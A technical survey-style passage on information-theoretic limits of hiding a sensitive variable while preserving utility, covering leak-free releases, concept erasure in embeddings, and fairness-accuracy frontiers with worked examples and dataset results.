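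For a yes-or-no secret, this method is practical even when X has many values. A thousand values give at most about 250,000 pairs in which one value's rate is below the average and the other's is above, which a solver can handle. With more possible secrets, a corner can involve more values of X, and the number of combinations grows quickly. If X has 56 values and the matrix has rank 14, the most the census data would allow, the general bound on the number of corners is about six trillion. Linear programs are easy to solve relative to their size, but in such cases the program may be too large to write down.

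### More values than secrets

The null-space condition is a set of |S| equations in |X| unknowns, so a non-zero solution always exists when X has more values than S. The designer can scale this solution down until the resulting beliefs are valid probabilities. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, three possible records are enough to allow some leak-free disclosure, however strongly the records correlate with the diagnosis.

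The amount may be tiny, though. Suppose, in the noisy bit example, that the value 1 comes in two variants with the same implications for S, and that one of them has a probability of only 0.001. X now has three values and S has two, so the test succeeds. But the hospital can release only a hint about which variant occurred, and that hint carries only 0.01 bits.

Rassouli and Gündüz give a lower bound on the leak-free information. Their bound groups all the values of X that have identical columns in P(S|X), with G denoting the group that X falls into. The hospital can always release at least H(X) − H(G) bits, because the differences within a group carry no information about S. In the medicines example all four columns differ, so this bound is zero, and all 0.915 bits come from mixing values with different implications for the diagnosis.

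Counting values does not help when S is continuous. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that if S and X are correlated and jointly Gaussian (both follow bell curves and have a linear relationship), any T that depends on X alone and is independent of S is also independent of X. For each value of X, S follows a bell curve of the same width, so a reader's beliefs about S are a blurred copy of her beliefs about X. Gaussian blurring loses no information in principle, so two different beliefs about X never give the same belief about S. A designer who can also observe S can simply subtract from X the part that S predicts and release the rest.

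### When the release also has to help with a given target

A release can be informative about X and independent of S but useless for predicting the target Y. With the three equally common conditions A, B and C, where the secret is whether a patient has A, a leak-free release can only shift belief between B and C. If the target is readmission, and the risk is 30 per cent for A and 10 per cent for both B and C, that shift does not change the predicted risk. No leak-free release then helps predict readmission.

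For a given target, Zhong and colleagues therefore add a condition on the matrix P(Y|X). They require a non-zero vector that lies in the null space of P(S|X) and is perpendicular to every vector in the null space of P(Y|X):

dim( Null P(S|X) ∩ Null P(Y|X)^⊥ ) ≥ 1

This condition is sufficient, because a non-zero vector perpendicular to the null space of P(Y|X) cannot lie in it, so the change of belief affects the prediction of Y. The condition is not necessary, although Zhong and colleagues present it as such. For example, if the secret stays the same and the target is whether the patient has B, the null space of P(S|X) consists of multiples of (0, 1, −1), and that of P(Y|X) consists of multiples of (1, 0, −1). These vectors are not perpendicular, so the condition fails. Yet the coin-tossing labels (1 for B, 2 for C and either for A) are independent of the secret and provide 0.46 bits about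 the target, because label 1 raises the probability of B from one third to two thirds and label 2 lowers it to zero.

A release can carry information about Y while revealing nothing about S if and only if some vector in the null space of P(S|X) lies outside the null space of P(Y|X). No such release exists when every row of P(Y|X) is a weighted sum of the rows of P(S|X), as in the readmission example.

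### The smallest principal inertia component

Calmon and colleagues reach the null-space condition through correlation. For any numerical feature f(X) with mean zero and variance one, the secret S explains a share of the variance equal to the average of E[f(X)|S]². The principal inertia components of S and X are these shares for a series of features, starting with the one that S predicts best, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Let δ be the smallest share for any feature. It equals the smallest principal inertia component if X has no more values than S, and zero if X has more.

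When δ = 0, some feature f has the same average for every value of the secret. Calmon and colleagues turn it into a release with two values, 1 and 2:

p(T = 1 | x) = 1/2 − ε f(x), with ε = 1 / (2 max |f|)

The term in f averages to zero over the patients with a given s, so T is 1 half the time for every s. T still depends on x, so it carries some information about X. For the three conditions, f is zero for A and takes opposite values for B and C, and the formula gives the coin-tossing labels. This construction shows that leak-free disclosure is possible, but it doesn't show how much information can be disclosed, because a two-valued release carries at most one bit.

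For the noisy copy, the only possible feature is the bit itself, written as ±1. Its average given S is ±0.8, so δ = 0.64. The lowest possible leakage per bit of utility is 0.531 in this example, and Calmon and colleagues prove that it never exceeds δ. They also show that δ for n independent pairs is the single-pair δ raised to the power n. For ten pairs this is 0.012, consistent with the 0.008 bits that leaked when the hospital released whether the number of ones was odd or even. Pooling can therefore make the leakage as small as the designer likes, but never exactly zero, because no power of 0.64 is zero.

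### The cap

The most that a leak-free release can carry about X is H(X|S), the point where the funnel's lower line leaves zero. Setting I(S;T) = 0 in the chain rule behind that line gives

I(X;T) = I(X;T|S) = H(X|S) − H(X|S,T) ≤ H(X|S)

A release reaches this cap exactly when S and T together determine X. In the medicines example, the cap is 1.62 bits, well above the 0.915 bits the best release achieves.

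The functional representation lemma shows when the cap can be reached. *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage* (Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2022) states that for any finite S and X, there is a T that is independent of S and that determines X when combined with S. T needs at most |S|(|X| − 1) + 1 values. The interval construction, which solved the funnel for records that determine the secret, produces such a T. Its segments depend on the secret, so the designer must either know the secret or be able to work it out from the record.

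If the record leaves the secret uncertain, only a designer who observes S directly can use the construction. Zamani and colleagues restate a bound showing that this designer can release at least H(X) − H(S) bits without leakage. For example, a hospital usually knows its patients' diagnoses. If a 20-bit record holds half a bit about a yes-or-no diagnosis, the hospital could release at least 19 bits and at most 19.5. Someone who has only the record can release only what the null space allows.

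### Erasing a concept from embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that represents a word or passage. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Developers train small classifiers on embeddings, for example to screen job applications, and these classifiers can pick up traces of gender or religion. Concept erasure tries to remove one such concept and keep everything else. Whoever erases the concept often doesn't know how others will use the embeddings, so the goal is to preserve information about X in general, as in the funnel.

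*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) applies the cap to this problem. It assumes that the embeddings form a finite set, which is reasonable for a vocabulary of words, and that each embedding belongs to only one group, so X determines S. Its method, the perfect erasure function (PEF), is simplest when every group has the same list of probabilities. Suppose that male and female words are equally common and that each group has two equally likely embeddings, x₁ and x₂ for male words and x₃ and x₄ for female words. PEF sends x₁ and x₃ to one output and x₂ and x₄ to another. The output is independent of the group, and the output and group together determine the embedding, so the method reaches the cap.

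For groups with different distributions, PEF chooses a common output distribution Q and randomly maps each group onto it. It keeps each mapping as close to one-to-one as possible by minimising the joint entropy of input and output. Exact minimisation is NP-hard, but a greedy method gets within 0.53 bits of the minimum. The candidates for Q are the groups' own distributions and the result of a numerical search.

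Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared PEF with five other methods on synthetic data. They drew 10,000 embeddings for each of two groups from that group's own random set of points in three dimensions. In two tests the groups had equal distributions (uniform or Gaussian), and in a third the distributions differed. They used classifiers to estimate how much information the erased embeddings still held about the group and about the original point. The paper plots the results against the two straight lines that bound the funnel curve but gives no table of values.

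| Method | How it works | Leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects away the direction it uses, and repeats | high | high |
| LEACE | gives all groups the same average embedding | high | high |
| DCA | Huang and El Gamal's funnel solver, with approximations suited to continuous data | high | high |
| FaRM and KRaM | train a nonlinear erasure function with objectives from data compression | low | low |
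| PEF | maps every group onto the same output distribution | none | at the cap for equal groups, below it for unequal ones |

LEACE leaks information because it aims to give the groups the same average, which prevents any linear classifier from separating them, but a nonlinear one may still do so. For example, if one group sits at −1 and 1 and the other at −2 and 2, both averages are zero, but the distance from zero identifies the group. FaRM and KRaM also protect against nonlinear classifiers, but in the paper's pictures of the erased data, their outputs collapse into a small region and lose much of the information that distinguished one embedding from another.

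The synthetic tests favour PEF because their data satisfy its assumptions exactly. Two tests on real text are more demanding. In one, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues erased gender from GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings. In the other, they erased religion from embeddings of online comments about Buddhists, Christians, Hindus, Jews, Muslims and others. These came from what the paper describes as a GPT-4 model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which produces 3,072 numbers per text. Mutual information is difficult to estimate for such long vectors, so they measured utility by how accurately a neural network could reconstruct the original embedding.

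PEF leaked clearly less than every other method in both tests. Its utility was only similar to that of FaRM, KRaM and DCA, so it did not repeat the large advantage in utility it had over the nonlinear methods on the synthetic data. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suspect this is because PEF has to estimate each group's distribution from a limited sample. They also trained a model to predict a comment's toxicity from the erased embeddings. With PEF, the predictions depended least on religion, and the prediction error rose only slightly.

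Erasure may also be less than perfect on real text. PEF treats each group differently, so someone first has to work out which group a new comment belongs to. Errors in that step or in the estimated distributions can leave information about religion in the output.

### Can unequal groups reach the cap?

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state that the cap is out of reach when the groups' distributions are not permutations of one another. This conflicts with the functional representation lemma, and a small example shows that the lemma is right. Let S be a fair bit. When S = 0, X is a or b with probability 0.5 each. When S = 1, X is c with probability 0.3 or d with probability 0.7. The cap is

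H(X|S) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.881 = 0.941 bits

Divide the interval from 0 to 1 at 0.5 for the first group and at 0.3 for the second. Using both cuts for both groups gives three segments, with lengths 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Let T be the number of the segment:

| X | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 2/7 | 5/7 |

In both groups, T takes its three values with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so it is independent of S. Someone who knows S can recover X from T, because no column contains two entries from the same group. T therefore carries the full 0.941 bits.

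Liu and Wang's earlier results already imply this, since their leak-free threshold holds for any distribution in which X determines S. Rassouli and Gündüz's lower bound, H(X) − H(G), also implies it. When X determines S, two values of X have identical columns exactly when they belong to the same group, so the bound equals the cap, H(X) − H(S).

Reaching the cap requires that S and T together determine X. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues wrongly infer that the mapping must therefore be one-to-one within each group, which would make the groups' distributions equal up to a permutation. The inference is valid if T is a deterministic function of X. But a random mapping can meet the requirement while sending one embedding to several outputs, as long as no two embeddings in the same group share an output. The paper's own method for unequal groups is random, so restricting the argument to deterministic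 mappings would exclude it.

The statement holds under that restriction, but in the example the only deterministic T that is independent of S is a constant, which has zero utility. The statement also holds if T may have no more values than each group has. The paper suggests using one group's distribution as Q. T then has two values, and the better choice, (0.5, 0.5), gives 0.698 bits. PEF's shortfall on unequal synthetic groups therefore comes from its choice of Q.

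Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues leave open which Q is best, but the interval construction gives it. Cutting the interval at the boundaries of all the groups produces pieces whose lengths are the probabilities in Q. No mapping can have a joint entropy below H(Q), because the output alone has entropy H(Q). With this Q, each output identifies the embedding within its group, so the joint entropy is exactly H(Q) and the release reaches the cap. To find this Q, the numerical search would have to allow more outputs than any single group has embeddings.

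Deterministic erasure still has a practical advantage. If the designer uses random outputs and releases T twice for the same item, with fresh randomness each time, the two outputs together can reveal S. In the example, 1 and 2 together can only come from a, and 2 and 3 together can only come from d. One of these pairs occurs 26 per cent of the time, and the reader then knows S for certain. The designer can avoid this by drawing one random output per word and reusing it, but a reader who obtains the table of outputs can again infer something about S.

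### A scrambled code counts as fully useful

Reaching the cap may be less useful than it seems, because mutual information doesn't depend on what the values mean. For example, two different codes can erase gender from four equally common words, "king", "man", "queen" and "woman". One merges "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". The other merges "king" with "woman" and "man" with "queen". Both codes are independent of gender and reach the cap of one bit. A reader can tell from the first code whether the word is royal, but learns nothing about that from the second. When the words in each gender group are equally likely, PEF's rule allows any one-to-one mapping between the groups, so it doesn't favor the first code.

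An example from Rassouli and Gündüz, restated here in terms of waiting times, shows how extreme the mismatch can be. Suppose that half of all patients have a condition and wait between zero and two hours, while the others wait between zero and one hour, with every time in each range equally likely. The clinic releases the minutes and seconds of each wait but not the hour. This release is independent of the condition, and it can carry arbitrarily many bits about the waiting time if the clock is precise enough. But someone estimating the wait still doesn't know whether to add an hour. Her mean squared error falls only from 0.27 to 0.19 square hours, and no release that is independent of the condition can reduce it further.

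Scrambling that only renames the values is harmless. A reader with enough data can learn the new names, and the mutual information is rightly unchanged. The second code for the four words loses information because it merges words that differ in the respect that matters, and no reader can recover the difference.

The cap is also still an upper limit despite the objection. By the data processing inequality, a leak-free release carries no more information about any target than it does about X, so it carries at most H(X|S) bits about the target. The objection does undermine the optimistic reading that a release at the cap is nearly as good as the original for any use.

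One remedy is to measure utility by squared error or by the probability of a wrong guess. Rassouli and Gündüz show that their linear program works equally well for both, with the same corners. In the medicines example, the release with the most mutual information allows an estimate of the number of medicines with a mean squared error of 0.325. The release that minimises squared error uses "3 or 4" a fifth of the time and never uses "1 or 3". Its error is 0.241, compared with 1.109 without a release. It carries slightly less information, 0.848 bits instead of 0.915. Guesses of the exact number are wrong 28 per cent of the time with the best leak-free release for that purpose, compared with 50 per cent without a release.

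Liu and Wang still use mutual information, but they require a minimum amount of it for each task on a list of possible tasks. Adding "is the word royal?" to the list, with a minimum of one bit, rules out the bad code for the four words and keeps the good one. This requires the designer to know roughly what people will use the data for, but concept erasure was meant for cases where she does not.

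## Predicting a target that is related to the hidden variable

When a hospital knows which target Y its researchers want to predict, the amount of information about Y it must withhold to hide S depends on how closely S and Y are related. If the diagnosis is unrelated to the length of a patient's stay, the hospital may be able to hide it without withholding any information about the stay. But when patients with the diagnosis nearly always stay longer, a release that hides the diagnosis can't reveal much about the stay either. The chain rule uses this relationship to give a lower bound on the capability tax.

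### A lower bound on the loss

The bound starts from the same step as the two-coin example:

I(Y;T) ≤ I(S,Y;T) = I(S;T) + I(Y;T|S)

The first term on the right is the leakage, which is at most ε. The second is at most I(X;Y|S), by the data processing inequality for a reader who knows S. Therefore

I(Y;T) ≤ ε + I(X;Y|S)

Subtracting this from the I(X;Y) bits that an unrestricted release carries gives a bound on the tax:

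tax ≥ I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|S) − ε

If X determines S, the chain rule gives I(X;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(X;Y|S), and the bound simplifies to

tax ≥ I(S;Y) − ε

The hospital has to give up all but ε bits of the information the diagnosis holds about the target. The same formula holds if X determines Y. In general the bound is I(S;Y) − I(S;Y|X) − ε, which is smaller because the record may not account for all of the link between S and Y, and the hospital can lose only the part it does account for.

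For example, suppose that half of all patients have the diagnosis, half attend a certain clinic, and the record reveals both facts. If attendance matches the diagnosis for 90 per cent of patients, then I(S;Y) = 0.531 bits, so a release that completely hides the diagnosis must lose at least 0.531 bits of the one bit of information about attendance. If attendance matches the diagnosis for 60 per cent of patients, the two are only weakly related and the bound is 0.029 bits, but the actual loss is larger.

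### The exact loss when nothing may leak

Zhao and colleagues find the exact loss when Y and S are both yes-or-no variables and X determines both of them. With zero leakage, the smallest possible loss is

Δ · H(S), where Δ = |P(Y=1|S=1) − P(Y=1|S=0)|

When attendance matches the diagnosis 90 per cent of the time, Δ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the loss is 0.8 bits, compared with the lower bound of 0.531. At 60 per cent, the loss is 0.2 bits, seven times the lower bound. If the two match with probability ½ + d, the exact loss is 2d bits, while the lower bound is about 2.9d² bits.

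The proof treats each released value t separately. Given t, let a be the probability that a patient without the diagnosis attends the clinic, and b the probability for a patient with it. Since t does not change the reader's belief about the diagnosis, her estimate of attendance is an average of a and b with fixed weights. Entropy is concave, so the best release makes a and b either 0 or 1 for every t. If a = b, the reader is certain about attendance. If a and b differ, attendance depends entirely on the diagnosis, so her uncertainty about attendance equals her uncertainty about the diagnosis, which is H(S) bits. Across all released values, a must average 0.1 and b must average 0.9. These averages differ by 0.8, so a and b must differ at least 80 per cent of the time.

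The best release therefore uses three messages:

| Message | Share of patients | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| "Attends" | 10% | all undiagnosed patients who attend, and a ninth of diagnosed patients who attend |
| "Does not attend" | 10% | all diagnosed patients who stay away, and a ninth of undiagnosed patients who stay away |
| "Attends if and only if diagnosed" | 80% | everyone else |

Half of the patients who receive each message have the diagnosis, so nothing leaks. The release carries 0.2 bits about attendance.

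The lower bound is loose because its first step replaces I(Y;T) with I(S,Y;T). These differ by I(S;T|Y), the information T gives about the diagnosis to someone who already knows whether the patient attends. If that person reads "attends if and only if diagnosed", they can work out the diagnosis. With the two coins, the number of heads determines whether they match, so this difference is zero and the bound equals the true loss of half a bit.

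The factor H(S) makes the loss largest when the two groups are equally common. If one per cent of patients have the diagnosis, H(S) is 0.08 bits, and the loss is less than a tenth of what it would be with equal groups and the same Δ. Zhao and colleagues explain that a predictor can then achieve independence by making more errors on the small group, which adds little to the average loss.

They also apply the formula to transferring predictors between settings, where S labels the setting. If the rate of the target condition differs between two hospitals, a representation that hides the hospital must have an average log loss of at least ΔH(S).

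### The information plane

Zhao and colleagues draw each representation as a point, with I(Y;T) on the horizontal axis and I(S;T) on the vertical axis. They call this the information plane. If X determines both variables, every point lies in a rectangle H(Y) wide and H(S) high, whose corners are:

| | Nothing about Y | Everything about Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Everything about S** | top left: of little use here | top right: release X |
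| **Nothing about S** | bottom left: release a constant | bottom right: the ideal |

Releasing X reaches one corner, and releasing a constant reaches the opposite one. The other two corners can be reached only if S and Y are independent. On the bottom edge, where T reveals nothing about S, the most T can keep about Y is H(Y) − ΔH(S), as above. On the right edge, where T keeps everything about Y, the lowest possible leakage is I(S;Y), which releasing Y itself achieves. Exchanging the roles of Y and S gives the corresponding points on the other two edges.

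As with the funnel, choosing randomly between releases makes the attainable region convex, so it contains the whole hexagon formed by these four edge points and the two attainable corners. Zhao and colleagues call the hexagon an inner bound because the attainable region may extend beyond it.

In the clinic example it does. The hospital can send "attends" to more of the diagnosed patients who attend, and "does not attend" to more of the undiagnosed patients who stay away. These messages then leak something about the diagnosis, but fewer patients get the uninformative third message. The table compares this release with the hexagon's edge when attendance matches the diagnosis 90 per cent of the time.

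| Leakage (bits) | Loss with the adjusted messages | Loss on the hexagon's edge | Lower bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.531 |
| 0.025 | 0.700 | 0.763 | 0.506 |
| 0.075 | 0.600 | 0.686 | 0.456 |
| 0.210 | 0.400 | 0.484 | 0.321 |
| 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first small amount of leakage recovers the most. When a message slightly shifts the reader's belief about the diagnosis, the number of better-informed patients grows in proportion to the shift, but the leakage grows with its square. The gain per leaked bit therefore grows without limit as leakage approaches zero. If attendance matches the diagnosis only 60 per cent of the time, leaking 0.008 bits cuts the loss from 0.2 to 0.1 bits. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) makes the same general point, that perfect privacy can leave zero utility where a small leakage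 would bring a large gain.

Even so, in the second row of the table, seeing "attends" raises a reader's estimate of the probability of the diagnosis from 50 to 67 per cent.

### Targets measured on a scale

For numerical targets such as the length of a stay, Zhao and colleagues measure utility as the share of Y's variance that T explains, and leakage as the share of S's variance it explains. If knowing T does not change the expected value of S, then T leaves at least ρ² of Y's variance unexplained, where ρ is the correlation between Y and S.

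To prove this, let the error be Y minus its best prediction from T. The best prediction is a function of T, so it is uncorrelated with S, and the error has the same covariance with S as Y does. The error's variance is therefore at least Cov(S,Y)²/Var(S), which equals ρ²Var(Y).

For Gaussian data this bound is exact. The hospital predicts Y from S by linear regression and releases the remainder, which is independent of S. This removes 9 per cent of the target's variance at ρ = 0.3 and 81 per cent at ρ = 0.9. The method requires X to contain at least two numbers, because any informative release based on a single Gaussian number correlated with S would leak information about S.

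If T may explain a share α of S's variance, with α no larger than ρ², the largest share of Y's variance it can explain is

(√((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)) + ρ√α)²

This is an upper limit for any distribution, and Gaussian data attain it. Geometrically, S, Y and T are arrows of length one, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is their correlation. Independence requires T to be at right angles to S. Turning T toward Y increases both utility and leakage until T reaches Y at α = ρ², where no information about Y is lost.

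Because the loss again depends on the square root of α, the first small amount of leakage reduces it the most. At ρ = 0.3, allowing T to explain one per cent of the variance of S reduces the loss from 9 to 4 per cent. At ρ = 0.9, the same allowance helps proportionally less, reducing the loss from 81 to 73 per cent.

These figures assume that X determines Y and S exactly. Zhao and colleagues also cover noisy data. In that case, the shares refer to the variance that X can explain, and ρ is the correlation between the best predictions of Y and S from X. Suppose a record explains 40 per cent of the variance in length of stay, and ρ = 0.3. Hiding S then lowers that 40 per cent by 9 per cent of its value, or 3.6 percentage points.

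For data that are not Gaussian, the loss may exceed ρ². When attendance and diagnosis match 90 per cent of the time, their correlation is 0.8, so the loss must be at least 64 per cent of the variance. The smallest achievable loss is 80 per cent, by the same argument as for bits.

### Certifying that a learned representation is not the best

The hexagon gives a test for representations that people train in practice. Zhao and colleagues prove that T is suboptimal if

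I(S;T) / I(S;Y) + H(Y|T) / (Δ · H(S)) > 1

The first fraction is T's leakage divided by the leakage from releasing Y itself. The second is the uncertainty about Y that remains given T, divided by the minimum that remains when the release must be independent of the hidden variable. The two fractions sum to 1 on the edge of the hexagon between Y and the best independent release. If the sum is greater than 1, some mixture of these two releases would be better than T.

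The first test used the Adult dataset from the 1994 US census, with 30,162 people for training and 15,060 for testing. The target was whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, and the sensitive variable was gender. Among men, 31.0 per cent earned that much, compared with 11.3 per cent of women. The test compared a logistic regression score, a linear representation, the hidden layer of a small neural network, and a network of the same design trained adversarially to hide gender.

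| | Logistic score | Linear | Neural network | Adversarial network | Limit on the edge of the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about income (bits) | 0.170 | 0.171 | 0.216 | 0.202 | at most 0.628 with no leakage |
| Information about gender (bits) | 0.103 | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.068 | at least 0.037 with full utility |

All four fail the test by a wide margin. The sum is about 5.2 for the adversarial network and between 5.8 and 6.5 for the others. The adversarial network's release contains 0.43 bits less information about income than the limit for a release with no leakage, yet it leaks almost twice as much as releasing income itself would.

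Most of the gap in utility probably arises because the limits assume that the census answers determine income exactly, which they don't, rather than from hiding gender. Even the ordinary neural network, which wasn't trained to hide gender, captured only 0.216 bits about income. The adversarial network captured 0.014 bits less about income than the ordinary one and leaked 0.024 bits less about gender.

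Zhao and colleagues note that imperfect features change the bound, but they still describe ΔH(S) as an additional loss. This cannot be true in general, because if X carried no information about Y, hiding S would add no loss. The remaining uncertainty about Y is always at least ΔH(S), but some or all of it may come from the features. The simpler bound I(S;Y) − ε accounts for imperfect features, as long as X determines S. For Adult, I(S;Y) is 0.037 bits, which is less than the adversarial network leaked, so this bound does not require any loss at that leakage.

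The second test used 1,823 law students, with undergraduate grades as the target and gender as the sensitive variable. The best of four methods explained 0.022 units of variance in grades, while the limit under independence was 0.040. The implied ρ² is only about 0.03, so hiding gender need not lose more than about 3 per cent of the variance if the Gaussian limit is attainable. As with Adult, much of the shortfall may arise because the features predict grades poorly.

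### Two frontiers for face images

Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024) estimate two curves in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* to separate the limits of the data from the limits of the task. The data-space tradeoff is the best that any function of the image can achieve. The label-space tradeoff also allows access to the true values of Y and S, so it shows the conflict that would remain with perfect information. Reaching a point between the two curves would require better data, because no function of the given images can achieve it.

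They measure utility by accuracy, and unfairness by differences between demographic groups in a classifier's yes-or-no predictions:

- Demographic parity compares the share of people in each group who get a "yes".
- Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people for whom "yes" is correct.
- Equalised odds averages the difference over people for whom "yes" is correct and people for whom "no" is correct.

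Exact demographic parity means that the prediction is independent of S, so the loss derived above applies. For two equally common groups whose rates of "yes" are 10 and 90 per cent, a prediction that satisfies parity can be right at most 60 per cent of the time. The other two criteria restrict only the dependence on S that remains once Y is known. A perfect classifier satisfies both, so their label-space curve is almost flat at 100 per cent accuracy.

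To estimate the curves, Dehdashtian and colleagues train a network called U-FaTE. Part of ResNet-18, a standard image network, extracts features from the image. A second stage finds functions of these features that depend strongly on Y and weakly on S. The measure of dependence can detect nonlinear relationships, and solving an eigenvalue problem gives the exact best functions for the current features. Training alternates between solving this problem and improving the feature extractor. They then train a small classifier to predict Y from the outputs of these functions. They repeat this process with different weights on fairness to trace the data-space curve. For the label-space curve, the network also receives Y and S as inputs.

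CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The target was whether a face has high cheekbones, and S combined sex and age into four groups. The paper also used FolkTables, a census dataset, with employment as the target and age as S. For equal opportunity and equalised odds, the gap between the two estimated curves was about 20 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers allowed a lot of unfairness, and about 40 points when they allowed little. These gaps reflect how much information about the target is missing from the inputs, not how far existing models are from the data-space curve.

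The paper reports such distances for FairFace, a dataset of faces from seven racial groups, with sex as the target and race as S. ARL trains a representation against an adversary that predicts S, FairHSIC penalises a statistical measure of dependence, and OptNet-ARL is a variant of ARL that solves for the adversary exactly. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent, followed by the gap between groups in percentage points.

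| Criterion | ARL | FairHSIC | OptNet-ARL | Data-space estimate | Label-space estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 93.4 / 1.3 | 91.0 / 1.3 | 92.9 / 1.7 | 96.2 / 0.3 | 100 / 0 |
| Equalised odds | 91.6 / 3.0 | 93.4 / 2.1 | 93.4 / 2.3 | 97.9 / 1.1 | 100 / 0 |
| Demographic parity | 92.5 / 6.1 | 91.4 / 5.9 | 93.3 / 5.8 | 94.4 / 3.1 | 100 / 3.1 |

The methods were 1 to 6 points less accurate than the data-space estimate and had larger gaps between groups. A perfect classifier would produce the 3.1-point gap in the last cell if the proportion of women differs by that much between racial groups.

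### A thousand pretrained models

Dehdashtian and colleagues then compared the curves with models that other people had trained. More than 100 were versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. CLIP can classify an image without further training ("zero-shot") by checking which of several text labels fits it best. More than 900 others were networks trained on labelled images, to which the researchers added a simple logistic classifier for each task.

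On CelebA, the CLIP models were inaccurate and very far from the data-space curve. Dehdashtian and colleagues suspect this is because captions seldom mention high cheekbones. Models trained on CommonPool, a web collection, tended to have smaller gaps between groups, but this is weak evidence of fairness on a task the models perform badly, since a classifier that always gives the same answer has no gap.

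The supervised networks did much better on CelebA. The best reached the data-space curve, but only at its unfair end, with gaps of more than 11 points in equal opportunity and equalised odds and more than 20 in demographic parity. More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps on the first two criteria.

On FairFace the CLIP models were accurate, since captions often reveal a person's sex. Two models trained on OpenAI's image collection came closest to the curves for equal opportunity. But more accurate CLIP models generally had larger gaps between groups, while more accurate supervised networks had smaller ones. So general improvements in a model do not reliably reduce its dependence on S.

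Later work supports this. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares image models that start from pretrained weights with models trained from scratch. Pretraining raised performance overall and for disadvantaged groups, but it did not consistently reduce the differences between groups.

None of these pretrained models was trained to hide S. Their distance from the curve therefore shows the room for improvement, but it is little evidence of how well methods for hiding a variable work.

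### Why the estimated curves are uncertain

Some supervised networks scored above the data-space curve on FairFace. Dehdashtian and colleagues suggest that these networks benefited from additional training data. But a pretrained network's features are still a function of the image, and the data-space tradeoff is supposed to cover every such function. More data can help someone find a better function, which may well explain why the networks did so well, but it doesn't enlarge the set of possible functions, so it can't explain how they exceeded a true limit. It is more likely that the estimated curve is too low, at least on FairFace.

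The paper acknowledges that U-FaTE is not guaranteed to find the optimum and that its curves are probably suboptimal. The FairFace estimates also look inconsistent with one another. According to the paper, accuracy and fairness do not conflict on that dataset, so the best accuracy should be about the same for all three criteria, but the estimates range from 94.4 to 97.9 per cent.

Another source of error works in the opposite direction. Dehdashtian and colleagues estimated the curves on all available images, without setting any aside for testing, so that poor generalisation would not affect the result. But a network can partly memorise its training images, which makes the estimated curve too high. Nobody knows which error is larger for a given dataset.

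*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the tradeoff from soft labels, without training a representation. A soft label gives the probability c that "yes" is correct for a person. For demographic parity, the most accurate fair classifier applies a separate threshold to each group. With equal-sized groups, it might require c ≥ 0.6 in one and c ≥ 0.4 in the other. Compared with a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, this changes only the predictions for people whose c is closest to 0.5, where a change reduces accuracy least. The method estimates the thresholds on one part of the data and the resulting error and unfairness on another. It repeats this for different thresholds to trace the tradeoff curve. Sharma and colleagues prove that each estimated point converges to the true value as the sample grows, and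 bound its bias.

Sharma and colleagues compared their curve with four other methods on synthetic data, on Adult, and on CIFAR-10H, a set of images that many people have labelled. Three of the methods always had higher error than the new curve at the same level of unfairness. The fourth, MIFPO, usually gave lower error for demographic parity. They explain that MIFPO optimises a different lower bound, which need not equal the best achievable error. A developer would therefore see a larger gap between a classifier and MIFPO's curve than between the same classifier and the new curve.

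The guarantees for the new method require accurate soft labels. For the Adult dataset, the labels came from a logistic regression model. If such a model is overconfident, its probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, and the estimated error will be too low. The method also covers only yes-or-no targets and two groups, and its classifier takes each person's group as an input.

Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, returns to mutual information but measures leakage as I(S;T|Y), the dependence that equalised odds restricts. Xu proves that mixing at most two deterministic predictors can reach or closely approach any point on the curve of best utility for each level of leakage, which is concave. On records of 45,000 bank customers, the estimated curve was nearly flat until leakage was close to zero and then dropped steeply, so allowing a very small leakage preserved almost all of the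 utility. The clinic example also shows a steep drop near zero, though with a different measure of leakage.

These estimates of leakage tend to be too high, because counting how often each combination of values occurs makes random variation look like dependence. Xu gives a formula for this bias in large samples. For 20 occupations and nine demographic groups, the formula gives a bias of about 0.004 bits with 576,000 people. With 2,500 people it gives about 0.9 bits, although it is only a rough guide for a sample that small.

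Estimates from trained adversaries tend to be too low, because a better adversary might find more. Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel (2024), in *Deep Privacy Funnel Model*, approach leakage in face recognition from the other side. They rearrange the identity behind the funnel's lower line,

I(S;T) = I(X;T) − H(X|S) + H(X|S,T)

and replace the last term with the loss of a network that reconstructs X from S and T. The network's loss cannot be below the true uncertainty, so the result is an upper bound. However, H(X|S) is unknown for faces. It is a constant, so developers can ignore it when training a network to leak less, but they need it to say how many bits still leak.

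Comparing groups by their yes-or-no predictions can also hide leakage. Xu found that several methods looked competitive on CelebA only after the researchers had converted predicted probabilities into yes-or-no answers. The probabilities still depended on the sensitive variable. A small gap between groups in the face-image comparison therefore does not show that the representation contains little information about S.

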